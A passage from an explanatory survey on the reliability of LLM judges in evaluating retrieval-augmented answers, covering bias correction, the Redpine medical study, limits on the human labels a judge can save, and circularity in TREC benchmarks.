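The method suits the all-or-nothing rule because it needs only a pass or fail for each answer from the person and the machine. However, like the Rogan–Gladen correction of an LLM judge, it does not correct for errors that people miss.

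Each system also needs its own human sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model, because the assumptions behind a correction may hold for one model but not the other. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can put a system's average score up to 5 points too high or too low. If it errs in opposite directions for two systems, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost 10 points.

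### The Redpine study

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) used prediction-powered inference on medical answers in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. Both work for Redpine, which sells AI systems access to scientific articles, and the study evaluates that product. They measured coverage, or how many required facts an answer states, but not whether citations support the answer.

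Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 179 questions from papers in Redpine's collection, each with two to four required claims, and three biomedical experts reviewed them. The same model then answered every question twice, once with web search alone and once with Redpine Science added. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, and by its verdicts coverage rose from 70.2% to 80.1% with Redpine, a gain of 10.0 points before rounding (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2). The design favored Redpine, which held the source paper for every question. The gain was 14.6 points when the paper was behind a paywall and 6.7 when it was free.

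The experts also labelled a sample of the answers without knowing which version they were reading. All three judged both answers to 22 randomly chosen questions, and a single expert judged each of 18 more. On the 22 questions, the gain was 24.9 points by the experts' verdicts and 29.9 by the judge's. The plain formula gives 10.0 + (24.9 − 29.9) = 5.0 points. Dorm and Vesterbacka used weights based on how they had sampled the questions and got 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

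Unlike the judge's own interval, the corrected interval includes zero. The judge's interval is narrower because it doesn't account for the judge's possible errors. The corrected one is especially wide because the judge found no difference on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts labelled only two of those. A better design would have had the experts label more of those 88 questions.

The experts themselves often disagreed, and much more in some fields than in others:

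| Field | Questions in the full set | Krippendorff's alpha between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 20 | 0.75 |
| Cardiology | 79 | 0.52 |
| Neuroimmunology | 60 | 0.23 |
| Immunology | 20 | 0.20 |

The immunology figure comes from at most 16 verdicts per expert. All three experts judged every question in the shared sample, so some were probably working outside their own field, as in the DeepFact pilot. Before the labelling began, Dorm and Vesterbacka decided to call a judge adequate only if the experts' agreement reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim, and 0.667 when contradictions had their own label. The experts reached 0.53 and 0.49, so Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about adequacy.

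### A limit on the saving

Dorner and colleagues proved how much a judge can reduce the need for human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between human and machine verdicts. However many answers the machine labels, each human label can be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the machine. They then showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. Each human label is then worth at most two, so the saving is at most half. The proof assumes that:

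- human verdicts are correct
- every answer either passes or fails
- people check a random sample
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers pass.

The last assumption matters most. If a system fails on 5% of answers and the judge is wrong on 5%, the judge's mistakes are as common as the failures it is supposed to count. Many of its flags may be false alarms, or it may miss most of the failures. A judge that passed every answer would agree with people 95% of the time here but would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

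In tests on a set of multiple-choice questions and a set of chatbot answers, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading 2024 models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers helped a little. The same limit applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts, because the proof doesn't depend on the judge being a machine.

However, checking a citation can be easier than writing a good answer, and in that case the limit doesn't apply. The judge that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used on Google's AI Overviews matched people on 98 of 100 claims, and about 11% of claims lacked support. If the judge's errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, each human label would be worth about five without the judge. But 100 claims is a small sample, and the true agreement could be as low as 93%, in which case each label would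 be worth only about 1.7. A team needs a reasonable number of human labels before it can know how many a judge will save.

### Whether machines can replace the annotators

One argument for replacing human annotators is that they make mistakes. Nahum and colleagues found wrong human labels by following up cases where language models disagreed with them, and the Redpine judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other (a mean kappa of 0.59 against 0.48). Another is the expense, since a large TREC campaign easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026).

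These results support using a model as a second reader more than as the only one. Nahum and colleagues often sided with the human label, and in DeepFact the expert and the checker were sometimes both wrong. Dorm and Vesterbacka describe their result as alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it. They also tested whether a judge agrees with each expert at least as well as the other experts do, and note that this test becomes easier to pass as the experts disagree more.

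Adding more models doesn't necessarily remove shared errors. Tamber and colleagues scored judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity on clear cases from *FaithBench*. Their best judge scored 84.0% alone, while a majority vote of that judge and three other models scored 80.2%.

A machine tuned to human labels can also learn the annotators' mistakes. That judge sees other summaries of the same article with the annotators' labels before judging a new one. These examples raised the same model's score from at most 68.8% to 84.0%, probably in part by showing what the article does and doesn't support. But Tamber and colleagues noticed errors in the labels, and if annotators repeatedly overlooked the same mistake, the judge can learn to overlook it too.

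Another objection is circularity, which arises when the same or similar models both write and judge the answers. Farzi and colleagues built a benchmark to study this and related problems, using systems submitted to TREC in 2025. They compared automatic judges' rankings of the systems with the official rankings. The automatic judges rated relevance, and the official scores measured content more than citations. The table converts the correlations between the rankings into the approximate share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

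| Track | Judge using Llama 3.1 | Judge using Qwen 2.5 | Simple program without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 74% | 75% | 63% |
| RAGTIME (coverage of required facts) | 85% | 84% | 69% |
| DRAGUN (judging news credibility) | 70% | 72% | 77% |

The simple program scores keywords and length, yet it beat both models on DRAGUN. The models did best on RAGTIME, where the official scores in this comparison came from a program that runs on Llama 3.3. A separate test of citation checking compared Llama 3.1 with that program, using the same prompt. Although the two models are closely related, they put only about 73% of pairs in the same order, partly because they combined the verdicts differently. The test included no human verdicts on support, so it can't show whether either model was right.

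The 2026 competition that Tran and colleagues won had a similar weakness. According to Dietz and Yang in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, people at NIST chose the questions a report should answer and wrote the reference answers, but a Llama model judged whether each report answered them and whether its citations supported its text. Dietz and Yang left a verification step out of their own report-writing system because it risked duplicating the official check. A system with such a step can discard any sentence the judge would flag, which raises its score even when the judge is wrong. Dietz and Yang built an automatic judge for the same competition, but still think reliable evaluation needs human assessors.

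The evidence is mixed on whether judge models favor their own answers. In a comparison by Tamber and colleagues, two judge models from other companies ranked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first for faithfulness, while Gemini ranked itself second.

More recent models still give different verdicts on faithfulness. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used GPT-5.1 both to write answers and to judge them. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged 220 of the same examples with the same instructions, kappa between the two models' verdicts was only 0.35. Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge changed the scores but not the order of the four main system designs. Levy and colleagues therefore rely on rankings and treat the scores as approximate. A team that needs to know how many answers are faithful can't rely on rankings, so it needs human verdicts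 on a random sample and a new comparison between human and machine verdicts whenever it changes the judge.
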